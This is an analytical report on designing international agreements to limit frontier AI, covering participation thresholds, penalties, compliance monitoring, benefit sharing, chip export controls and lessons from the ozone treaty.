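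The penalty turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem with a tipping point, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the others to do. If twelve have joined and the rest hesitate, each member gains slightly by leaving, and the treaty can shrink back to four.

A minimum participation clause deals with the coordination problem by providing that a treaty binds no one until a specified number or group of states has ratified it. If the twenty states set the number at fourteen, ratifying early carries no risk, because a state has no obligations while fewer than fourteen have ratified. The fourteenth state to ratify brings the treaty into force and gets 10.5 instead of nothing. Every remaining state then does better by joining, so membership grows to twenty.

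Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions, together with a minimum participation clause, may sustain full cooperation. If it does, no trade is restricted, because there are no outsiders left to punish. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined the two.

The clause works only with the penalty. Without it, fourteen members would get 10.5 each, but any of them could leave once the treaty was in force and get 13. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership later falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text says otherwise. The clause also means that if only ten states ratify, they get nothing, even though four of them could have had a small treaty without the clause.

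The example also leaves out retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that proposals for "climate clubs" assume outsiders won't retaliate against tariffs. In their model, retaliation always raises the tipping point above half of the other states, and it can remove the incentive to join. If each outsider in the twenty-state example could lower every member's payoff by 0.1, a state would gain by joining only once fifteen others had joined. A clause bringing the treaty into force at fourteen members would then do so too early, and members would start to leave.

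Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the clause on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. A group could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, or link the two so that contributors and non-contributors penalised each other. In one version, a single vote imposed the link. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

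When the tipping point was four players out of five, all twenty groups tried the link under the single-vote rule, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Under the threshold rule, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. With a tipping point of three, the success rates were closer, with fifteen of nineteen groups succeeding under the single-vote rule and almost all of nineteen under the threshold rule. Part of the threshold rule's advantage follows from its design, because it committed the players who had voted for the link. Fewer groups tried the link at first when they needed a majority, which may be the more informative result.

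### Why states accept the clause

States that could free-ride on a treaty have a reason to oppose a minimum participation rule, because it makes free-riding harder. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) studied why such states accept one anyway. In their three-stage game, the states' choices determine both the minimum number of members and the number that join. The paper shows that states can all agree on a minimum participation rule even when some don't intend to join the treaty. The published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), describes the states as choosing to "tie their hands".

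The twenty-state example without penalties suggests why. Suppose a treaty needed fourteen members to start and would really collapse if one withdrew. Each member would get 10.5, compared with 0.5 in the coalition of four, and each outsider would get 14, compared with 4. Even a government that hoped to be one of the six outsiders would vote for the rule, because the rule would make the fourteen do more.

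People may be less willing to accept that arrangement than the theory implies. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports experiments in which players voted on the minimum number of participants. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to take part. When the best outcome required only some players, they often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have made them better off, possibly because they thought it unfair that others would free-ride. Governments may behave differently from students in a laboratory, but legislators do complain about foreign free-riders. An AI treaty that required ratification by every capable state might therefore win domestic support more easily than one that exempted a few.

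### Where AI departs from the model

#### Few states matter

Only a handful of states can build frontier AI, and in Barrett's theory cooperation is easier when fewer states are involved. In the FAO model, if only two countries share a problem, both sign the treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models just two states because so few have the computing power and talent that superintelligence would require.

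One capable outsider could deprive an AI treaty of nearly all its value by building the system that the members had agreed not to build. A pollution treaty is less vulnerable, because if one of twenty states stays out, the others lose only that state's cuts.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between China and the NATO states. In his scenario, an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so even a short delay in noticing such a project could matter.

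This weakness also changes the incentives, partly for the better. If restraint protects anyone only when every capable state joins, no state can free-ride, because a state that resumes training destroys the safety it was enjoying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" on similar grounds. Each side prefers joint restraint to a race, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Joint restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, as in the twenty-state example with penalties, but here states need reliable evidence about each other, rather than penalties, to reach joint restraint.

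That conclusion depends on what governments believe about the danger. If a government thinks it can build superintelligence safely and dominate its rivals, racing is its best choice whether or not the others hold back, and the problem is a prisoners' dilemma again.

#### They are unequal

Roussel and colleagues examine how unequal strength affects the choice. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about the technology, and the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe victory. There are four possible situations:

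- Both states pause because catastrophe looks too costly.
- Both race, most typically when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but may race if they don't.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last of these does not arise among identical states. It also complicates a treaty, because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether either side can win.

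Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite expert statements and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is fair evidence about the public but weaker evidence about governments, whose beliefs matter in the model. In 2025 the American government rejected global control of AI outright.

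Grabisch and colleagues also report, from earlier work on pollution, that a large coalition of unequal countries can be stable, but only if it includes many that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty made up mostly of states that cannot train frontier models would be this kind of coalition.

A state that stays out of a treaty may not be a free-rider. Barrett distinguishes states that want the common good but won't contribute to it from states that have no interest in it, and thinks sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders. A government that sincerely thinks the danger of AI is exaggerated belongs in the second group. Penalties might still make it join, but it would probably regard them as coercion, and payments might be needed to make the bargain look fair.

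#### A clause that names states

A simple count such as "fourteen ratifications" would suit an AI treaty badly, because fourteen states without frontier AI could bring it into force. The entry-into-force clause would have to name the states that must ratify, or require that members together hold a certain share of the world's advanced chips. If it named the United States and China, neither would be bound until the other had ratified. But either could also block the treaty and demand concessions in return for ratifying.

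The clause would do nothing about a state that becomes capable later, but the controls Scher and colleagues propose on exports of chips and chip-making machines to outsiders could help. In the twenty-state example, such controls would make staying out less attractive and, unlike a tariff, would also reduce the damage an outsider can do.

### Deterring cheats without deterring members

The analysis so far assumes that states can see who is contributing. Barrett argues that when they can, compliance is a smaller problem than participation. The worst thing a member can profitably do is act as if it had never joined, so a punishment that deters states from staying out also deters members from cheating. Harstad argues that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a state that defects can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice.

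Harstad's point seems stronger for AI. A state that hid a training run would get the benefits of both membership and cheating, possibly for months. Heavier penalties could deter this, but they can also drive away honest members, who may worry about being punished by mistake.

In a simple model from 2026, the penalty for cheating must fall within a "fine window", high enough to deter cheating but low enough to keep joining worthwhile. A single AI developer can join a scheme and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. Staying out has a value of 0. The values are illustrative and could be in billions of euros.

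| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | value of membership | 0.48 |
| C | cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| G | extra gain from secretly breaking them | 0.35 |
| H | cost of hiding the violation | 0.10 |
| p_cheat | probability that a cheat is penalised | 0.50 |
| p_honest | probability that an honest member is penalised by mistake | 0.06 |
| F | loss from a penalty, such as a fine or a lost licence | to be set |

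An honest member expects a payoff of V − C − p_honest × F, and a cheat expects V + G − H − p_cheat × F. The cheat saves the cost of compliance (C) and gains G, but it has to hide what it is doing (H) and runs a greater risk of the penalty (F).

Honesty is better than cheating if the penalty F is greater than (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest). With these values, that is 0.45 / 0.44, or about 1.02. Joining honestly is better than staying out if F is less than (V − C) / p_honest, which is 0.28 / 0.06, or about 4.67. Any penalty between 1.02 and 4.67 satisfies both conditions.

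When inspection is poor, there may be no penalty that both deters cheating and keeps members in the treaty. If inspectors caught cheats only a quarter of the time and wrongly penalised honest members 12% of the time, the penalty would have to be above 3.46 to deter cheating and below 2.33 to keep members. Better detection lowers the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating. Fewer wrongful penalties also lower that minimum and raise the maximum that members will accept, so accurate inspection is more useful than a larger fine.

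The window also depends on how many others take part. In the model, membership is worth 0.80 times the share of relevant frontier AI capacity that is inside the scheme and verified. The table's value of 0.48 assumes a share of 60%. If the share falls below about 33%, the upper limit drops below the lower one and the window closes. So a scheme like this also has a tipping point, and a minimum participation clause based on capacity could help it start.

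The model was built for developers, and states differ from them in ways that mostly narrow the window. A government can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but nobody can collect a fine from the United States or China against its will. The other members would need a penalty they can impose themselves, such as cutting off the state's supply of chips. A state can also usually leave the treaty, and might do so before the penalty takes effect.

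Staying out may not be worth 0 to a state either. An outsider could gain from the members' restraint, and the model leaves out this free-riding. If the outsider gained 0.20, the upper limit in the example would fall from 4.67 to 1.33, and the window would nearly disappear. Penalties on outsiders would raise the limit again.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a closer model for states. A leader and a follower agree to pause frontier AI, but each could secretly resume. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter this, and its burden on each state must not exceed what that state gains from cooperating. As in the fine window, the temptation to cheat sets a lower limit on monitoring, and the value of taking part sets an upper limit.

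In Gan's model, the two limits move towards each other during the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side would have less time to respond. In his example, where computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and adequate monitoring then costs more than cooperation is worth.

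Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both states also carry out verified safety research, the period is 25.5 months. The exact dates depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts. A race also remains a stable outcome throughout. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year American-Chinese pause. On Gan's figures, such a pause would stop being worthwhile well before its end unless monitoring became much cheaper or the two governments could respond to a violation much faster.

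## What members can be offered

In the twenty-state example, each state after the fourth loses 2.5 by joining. Penalties on outsiders or benefits reserved for members can eliminate that loss.

Suppose the benefit is worth b to a state, and outsiders can find a substitute worth s. The state expects the members to keep their promise with probability q, and falls back on the substitute if they don't. Joining then pays when

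q × (b − s) > 2.5

A benefit worth 6 is more than enough to persuade a state to join if outsiders have no substitute and the state is sure that members will deliver. A substitute worth 2 reduces the advantage of joining to 4. If the state also sees only a 60% chance that members will deliver, the expected advantage falls to 2.4 and the state stays out.

Someone also has to supply the benefit. Twenty identical states cannot attract one another with cash, because the payments cancel out. They need to offer something that gives the recipient more than the provider loses.

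### Benefits as payment for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain of this kind for AI. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the agreement. Members would regulate their own frontier AI developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement, partly through export controls on chips.

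The benefits compensate member states for the burden of the safety rules. O'Keefe suggests that recipients choose from a menu that includes subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes several reasons for sharing the benefits of AI. Governments may want to help poorer countries grow their economies, to help them develop and regulate technology for themselves, or to get something in return, such as agreement to safety standards or support for export controls. These aims can conflict, because a government that shares AI to gain influence benefits when the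 recipient comes to depend on it, while a recipient that wants self-determination is trying to avoid that dependence.

Some benefits are better given to all countries than only to members. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because satellite collisions are bad for all of them. Dennis and colleagues see a similar case for sharing defensive cyber tools and AI that detects dangerous pathogens, since attacks and epidemics cross borders.

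### Chips and computing power

Access to advanced chips is probably the most valuable benefit that members could withhold from outsiders. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips, and according to O'Keefe, Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a regime based on this bottleneck. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This rule would also penalize states that stay out. The bottleneck may not last, because China is trying to build its own chip industry.

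Giving members chips also has drawbacks. Chips are scarce, so exports leave fewer for developers at home, and the same chips that run a hospital's software can help train a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, used dozens of interviews to map the debate in Washington. One influential camp, strong among national security officials, thinks the risks of letting transformative AI spread beyond a handful of close allies outweigh the gains from exports.

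States gain most from chips when they have the money, electricity and engineers to use them. Dennis and colleagues mention that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing frontier capabilities. China would gain too, since American export controls restrict its supply. In a treaty between the two leading AI states, relief from those controls may be one of the few benefits the United States could offer that China cannot yet provide for itself. But relief would also help China catch up, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states most often race when they are nearly level.

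Supervised computing power is a compromise in which the giver keeps the chips in its own data centres and lets the recipient use them through the cloud. The giver can adjust or end this access, and the cloud provider can classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into chips might one day allow similar supervision of exported hardware, but Dennis and colleagues think these controls need substantial further research. Recipients may dislike being watched, and computing power is of limited use to a country without engineers.

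### Access to models

Letting another country use an existing model takes some of the developer's computing time and adds some risk of misuse, but it can also bring in customers. This makes access fairly easy to offer. It can be worth a lot to people in poor countries if they have a reliable internet connection, but about a third of the world's population lacks one. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

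Companies already refuse access to whole countries. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other states, though people can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

But companies sell access almost everywhere else, so a government cannot offer it as a reward for membership unless it first stops the sales. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier AI state might deliberately restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. A state offered that deal would have good reason to call it coercion.

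### Money

Money is the most flexible benefit, and members can easily withhold it from outsiders. States with few engineers and poor internet connections can still use it. It also spreads dangerous capability less directly than chips or models do, although a recipient could spend it on either.

Finding donors is harder. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable share of the world's economic output. The promise costs a company little unless it earns those profits, when it could owe a great deal. OpenAI's original structure capped investors' returns with a similar aim, but by early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to move away from it.

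Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Members could also pay into a common fund, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do, or a public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Those shares would gain value as the industry did, so the body's holdings would be worth most when AI was changing the economy most.

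### Training and the Shanghai organisation

Technical training is cheap and fairly safe to give. Its main drawback for the recipient country is that trained people leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure showing that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Members can reserve course places for their own citizens, but they can't stop graduates from taking their knowledge to a non-member.

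WAICO, the China-led organisation in Shanghai, relies heavily on this kind of benefit in its plans for developing countries. China made a similar offer in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which named "shared benefits" as a fundamental principle and promised poorer countries help with AI infrastructure, products and services. The United States later pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI.

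WAICO asks little of its members. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with "more laissez-faire offers" of Chinese technology. A government that can get training through WAICO without accepting safety rules has less reason to accept them for similar help from the United States. In the formula, China's offer raises s. If China joined the safety agreement, it could attach the same conditions to its own aid, so that neither country's offer would undercut the other's.

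### A say in decisions

Many states have had almost no part in writing the rules for AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN review of seven international AI initiatives from outside the United Nations. Only the members of the G7, seven rich democracies, were parties to all of them, and 118 countries were parties to none.

A vote is easy to withhold from outsiders and uses up no chips or money. But the states that grant it give up some control, and the more the vote is worth, the more they give up. Leading states give up little by offering seats on a committee that only advises, but such seats will attract few other states. A real say over which models developers may train or release would shift power between states, and a government with its own AI programme might demand at least that before giving the programme up.

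### What nuclear and chemical agreements offered

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not build nuclear weapons. Its technical cooperation projects help members develop nuclear skills. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, supports peaceful uses of chemistry. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats both kinds of help as incentives to take part. It lists 178 member states for the IAEA and 193 for the OPCW.

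Those numbers are weak evidence that the help persuaded states to join. A government might join the Chemical Weapons Convention because it fears its neighbours' weapons, or because the convention restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with outsiders. The nuclear record gives more reason for doubt. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. A state can therefore get the agency's help without accepting the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, and the help was not enough to persuade those three to join. O'Keefe adds that some people in developing countries feel such programmes have not delivered what they promised. Their governments may well ask for more, or for earlier payment, in a bargain over AI.

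Help with peaceful uses can spread the capability that an agreement is supposed to contain. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Peaceful and harmful uses are even harder to separate in AI, because one general-purpose model can serve both a clinic and someone trying to make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind (2023) acknowledged a tension between sharing AI's benefits and preventing the spread of dangerous systems. If members can download the model itself, the provider cannot recall it when a danger is discovered.

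Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and narrow AI applications for health care or farming. That seems sensible as development policy, but it will not do much to attract states that hope to build frontier AI, because such help is useless for building it.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Access to a closed model is worth less if outsiders can get a model nearly as good for free. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap in capability was similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

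The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. The two groups used different methods, so the later figure is not good evidence that the gap has widened again.

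An agreement that offered members the best closed models would therefore give them a head start of roughly four to seven months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that it is too late to keep powerful cyber capabilities from malicious users. Even so, a government could use those months to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers had equally good tools. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, many people also still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A tax office or a school can more easily wait for open models to catch up.

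A cap on training could remove members' head start over open-weight models. If members froze their models' capabilities, open-weight models from elsewhere might catch up within months, and access to the members' models would then add almost nothing. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover open-weight releases too. That would require China's cooperation, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

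Chips are a more lasting incentive than model access. A country can download an open-weight model for free, but it needs a lot of hardware to run it nationwide.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the American company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer.

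The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

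Exclusion was quick but very crude, and Americans lost access to the models along with everyone else. A treaty could avoid some of this by sorting users by the country they are in instead of by nationality, as companies already do.

The episode showed other governments how suddenly they could lose access to these models, though it broke no treaty promise, because no treaty had promised foreigners access. Euronews (2026) quoted Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, who complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option."

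Access remained uncertain in other ways. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, reports that under government pressure OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Foreign governments cannot judge how secure their access is without seeing the rules.

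In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) expects the damage to last. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance set off a search for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration responded with new safeguards, but distrust remained, and the European Union's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States. Kerry counts some 46 countries that are now spending public money on their own AI projects. Governments whose projects succeed will be less interested in an offer of American models.

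A disappointed member could end up worse off than in the formula, where it falls back on the substitute. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country which has planned around a benefit may be more vulnerable when the giver takes it away than if it had never had it. A government that has built its public services on a foreign AI model might also give in to new demands so that it can keep using the model.

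### Making a promise of access believable

The giver and the recipient of benefits each want protection against the other. O'Keefe wants benefits that are "robust to their defection", so that a recipient cannot leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights. The recipient wants benefits that the giver cannot cut off if a new government takes office or the current one changes its mind.

| Benefit | What the giver can cut off | What a member keeps if it leaves |
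|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | All of it, almost at once | Nothing beyond the work already done |
| Computing power through the cloud | All of it, almost at once | Any models it has trained and copied |
| Chips on the member's territory | New deliveries and support | The chips |
| A downloaded model | Later versions | The model |
| Money | Future payments | What it has already received |
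| Training | Future courses | The skills |

A benefit that is safe for one side is usually risky for the other. Training is a partial exception, because the recipient keeps the skills and they do fairly little harm if it leaves the agreement. For chips and models, an agreement can only divide the risk between the two sides.

Both sides could proceed in small steps. The members might provide some computing power, then more once the recipient has admitted inspectors. Neither side would gain much by cheating at any one step.

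The agreement could also list the grounds for suspending access and require a vote of the members, so that no single government could end it. The United States, which justified the June order on grounds of national security, would surely insist on an exception for emergencies. One compromise would let a supplier suspend access immediately, but only for thirty days unless the other members agreed to extend the suspension. That would not have prevented the June withdrawal, which lasted less than three weeks, but it would stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent. The United States would also need to change its own law, because an American company will obey a lawful order from Washington even if the order violates a treaty.

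A supplier could make its own withdrawal more expensive by depositing money with a neutral body, which would pay it to the recipients if the supplier cut them off without good cause. Members could also arrange for several countries to supply models and host data centres, which would address Carney's objection to having only one option.

Reputation also offers some protection, because a supplier that breaks its word will find it harder to sell abroad. For now that protection is probably weak. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to give the Trump administration second thoughts. Better substitutes would make American access less valuable to recipients, but they would also make American promises more believable, because recipients could switch suppliers if the United States broke them.

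None of these devices would work well against a state that had gained a decisive advantage from AI, because it would have little to fear from losing a deposit or damaging its reputation. Promises to share wealth after that point, as under the Windfall Clause, are therefore the hardest to believe, and a cautious government would ask for more of its benefits early, in cash, skills and equipment.

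## What outsiders can be made to pay

Withholding a benefit is a mild way to discourage states from staying out of a treaty. Members can go further and cut off trade they would otherwise have with outsiders. In the twenty-state example, such a penalty could sustain full membership once most states had joined. For this to work, the members must control something that outsiders want and can't buy elsewhere. Outsiders must also believe that the members would carry out the threat, even though they would lose sales by doing so.

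### The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989, with about thirty members.

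Members had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders within a year of that date, and stop exporting the chemicals to them from 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals. The drafters had planned a third ban, on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as a circuit board cleaned with CFC solvent, but experts judged it impracticable and the members never adopted it. Even without signing, an outsider could escape the bans if a meeting of the members found that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

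Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the trade restriction the main incentive to join and reports that the threat alone was enough to change states' behaviour. Outsiders believed the threat because a trade ban would protect the members' own industries as well as the ozone layer. If members had closed their CFC factories and gone on trading freely, production would have moved to outsiders, a problem economists call leakage.

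Other accounts give more credit to money. China and India refused to join without help paying for substitutes. In June 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover developing countries' compliance costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007, according to Barrett, contributions had reached $2.27 billion.

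The fund probably mattered more than the trade rules in these two cases, since the rules had been in the text from the start and had not been enough. Both countries had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves, so the ban put less pressure on them. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the usual example of a country moved by the trade rules, because its manufacturers exported goods that depended on the chemicals and stood to lose their markets. The two incentives probably also strengthened each other. An exporter lost fairly little trade by staying out of a treaty with thirty members, but each state that the fund brought in closed another market to those still outside. By September 2009 every member state of the United Nations had joined, and the treaty now has 198 members, including the European Union.

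The Kigali Amendment of 2016 gives some evidence that this design works. It extended the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares the emissions of states that joined with a weighted average of those that did not. HFC emissions fell sharply among Kigali's members, while the same method found no detectable effect from the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement on climate change. The paper attributes this difference to Kigali's members being able to deny something of value to a single defector, whereas members of the other two can only threaten to let the whole effort fail. The comparison does not show whether the ban or the fund matters more, because Kigali inherited both, and its own ban on trade with outsiders does not begin until 2033.

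The ozone treaty also benefited from unusually favorable circumstances. Barrett points out that the damage from ozone loss was severe, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies making the old chemicals were best placed to sell the new ones. A chip company that stops selling to an outsider has no such replacement product to offer.

### Climate clubs

The ozone treaty's bans applied to a narrow group of products. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty for countries that stay outside a climate agreement. Club members would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders, whether or not making the goods had caused emissions.

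Nordhaus modeled fifteen regions, testing tariffs on outsiders from zero to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton. Without a tariff, no large club was stable. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, participation was far from complete even with the 10% tariff.

The threat is believable in the model because a small tariff usually benefits the country that charges it if nobody retaliates. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders would accept the tariff without retaliating. In the model, the penalty must also grow with what the treaty demands. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the military balance would hardly give it up to avoid a 10% tariff.

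Threats of larger penalties are harder to believe, and Barrett adds that the penalties may start a trade war if outsiders think the underlying agreement is unfair. He also argues that the same penalties must apply to members that break the rules, because otherwise a state could escape them by joining and then doing nothing.

### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues (2023) apply trade penalties to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, as meeting common standards of AI regulation. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell specialised chips to those jurisdictions. This addresses Barrett's point about members that break the rules, since a state whose regulator stopped doing its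 job would lose its certification.

Governments already run schemes like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose supervision it judges too weak. The Financial Action Task Force, a body with about forty members, publishes lists of jurisdictions with poor controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. Its lists can hurt states that had no vote on the standards, which is a large part of why the pressure works and why people resent it.

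The import ban has the same weakness as the third ban in the ozone treaty. Customs officers could not tell whether an engineer had designed a pump with an uncertified model, just as they could not tell whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs. Blocking AI services themselves would be easier, since their customers have to connect to an identifiable provider.

A proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, avoids much of this difficulty by controlling an input, the chips. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would ban chip exports to uncertified states and would grow out of existing export controls in stages. Manufacturers would first give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Inspectors would then track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits, and later the chips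 might have built-in security features.

Belfield thinks AI chips would be easier to control than nuclear technology is. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, covers goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers. But his case depends on frontier training still needing very large numbers of chips in one place. He acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the scheme much less attractive.

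### Denial as a ladder

The treaty that Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team drafted relies more heavily on denial. Under the team's plan, members would deny outsiders chips and chip-making machines. They would also block AI services from outside, so that foreign companies could not undercut members' companies by neglecting safety. The block on services resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, because members' companies would want their governments to enforce it.

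Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue such work would risk arrest. For states that already hold many advanced chips, the team proposes inducements first, then trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. Any state that seemed to be building superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty, could face cyber operations and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

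An outsider with no chips could still rent computing power in a member's data centre, where monitoring could rule out prohibited training. A stricter coalition could refuse to rent to outsiders at all and cut off their access to its models. That would increase the pressure on them, but it would also take AI away from hospitals and schools in countries that were not building anything dangerous.

Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the team expects an outsider's stock to shrink over time, which would help the members. Chip-making machines deserve tighter controls because a country that has them can keep producing chips for many years. The team concedes that outsiders could keep improving their algorithms and so need fewer chips, but it thinks such research would take many years to cancel out the members' advantage in computing power.

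### Who can cut off whom

The number of governments that must agree to refuse supply depends on where the suppliers are in the chain. One supplier can stop the finished product by itself if the suppliers carry out successive steps, but if they compete at the same step, all of them must refuse, because the buyer can turn to any that keeps selling.

| Step or input | Main suppliers | Government with most control | What weakens its position |
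|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia and other American companies | United States | The companies depend on factories in Taiwan |
| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan | It needs foreign machines and American military support |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | ASML uses American and German components |
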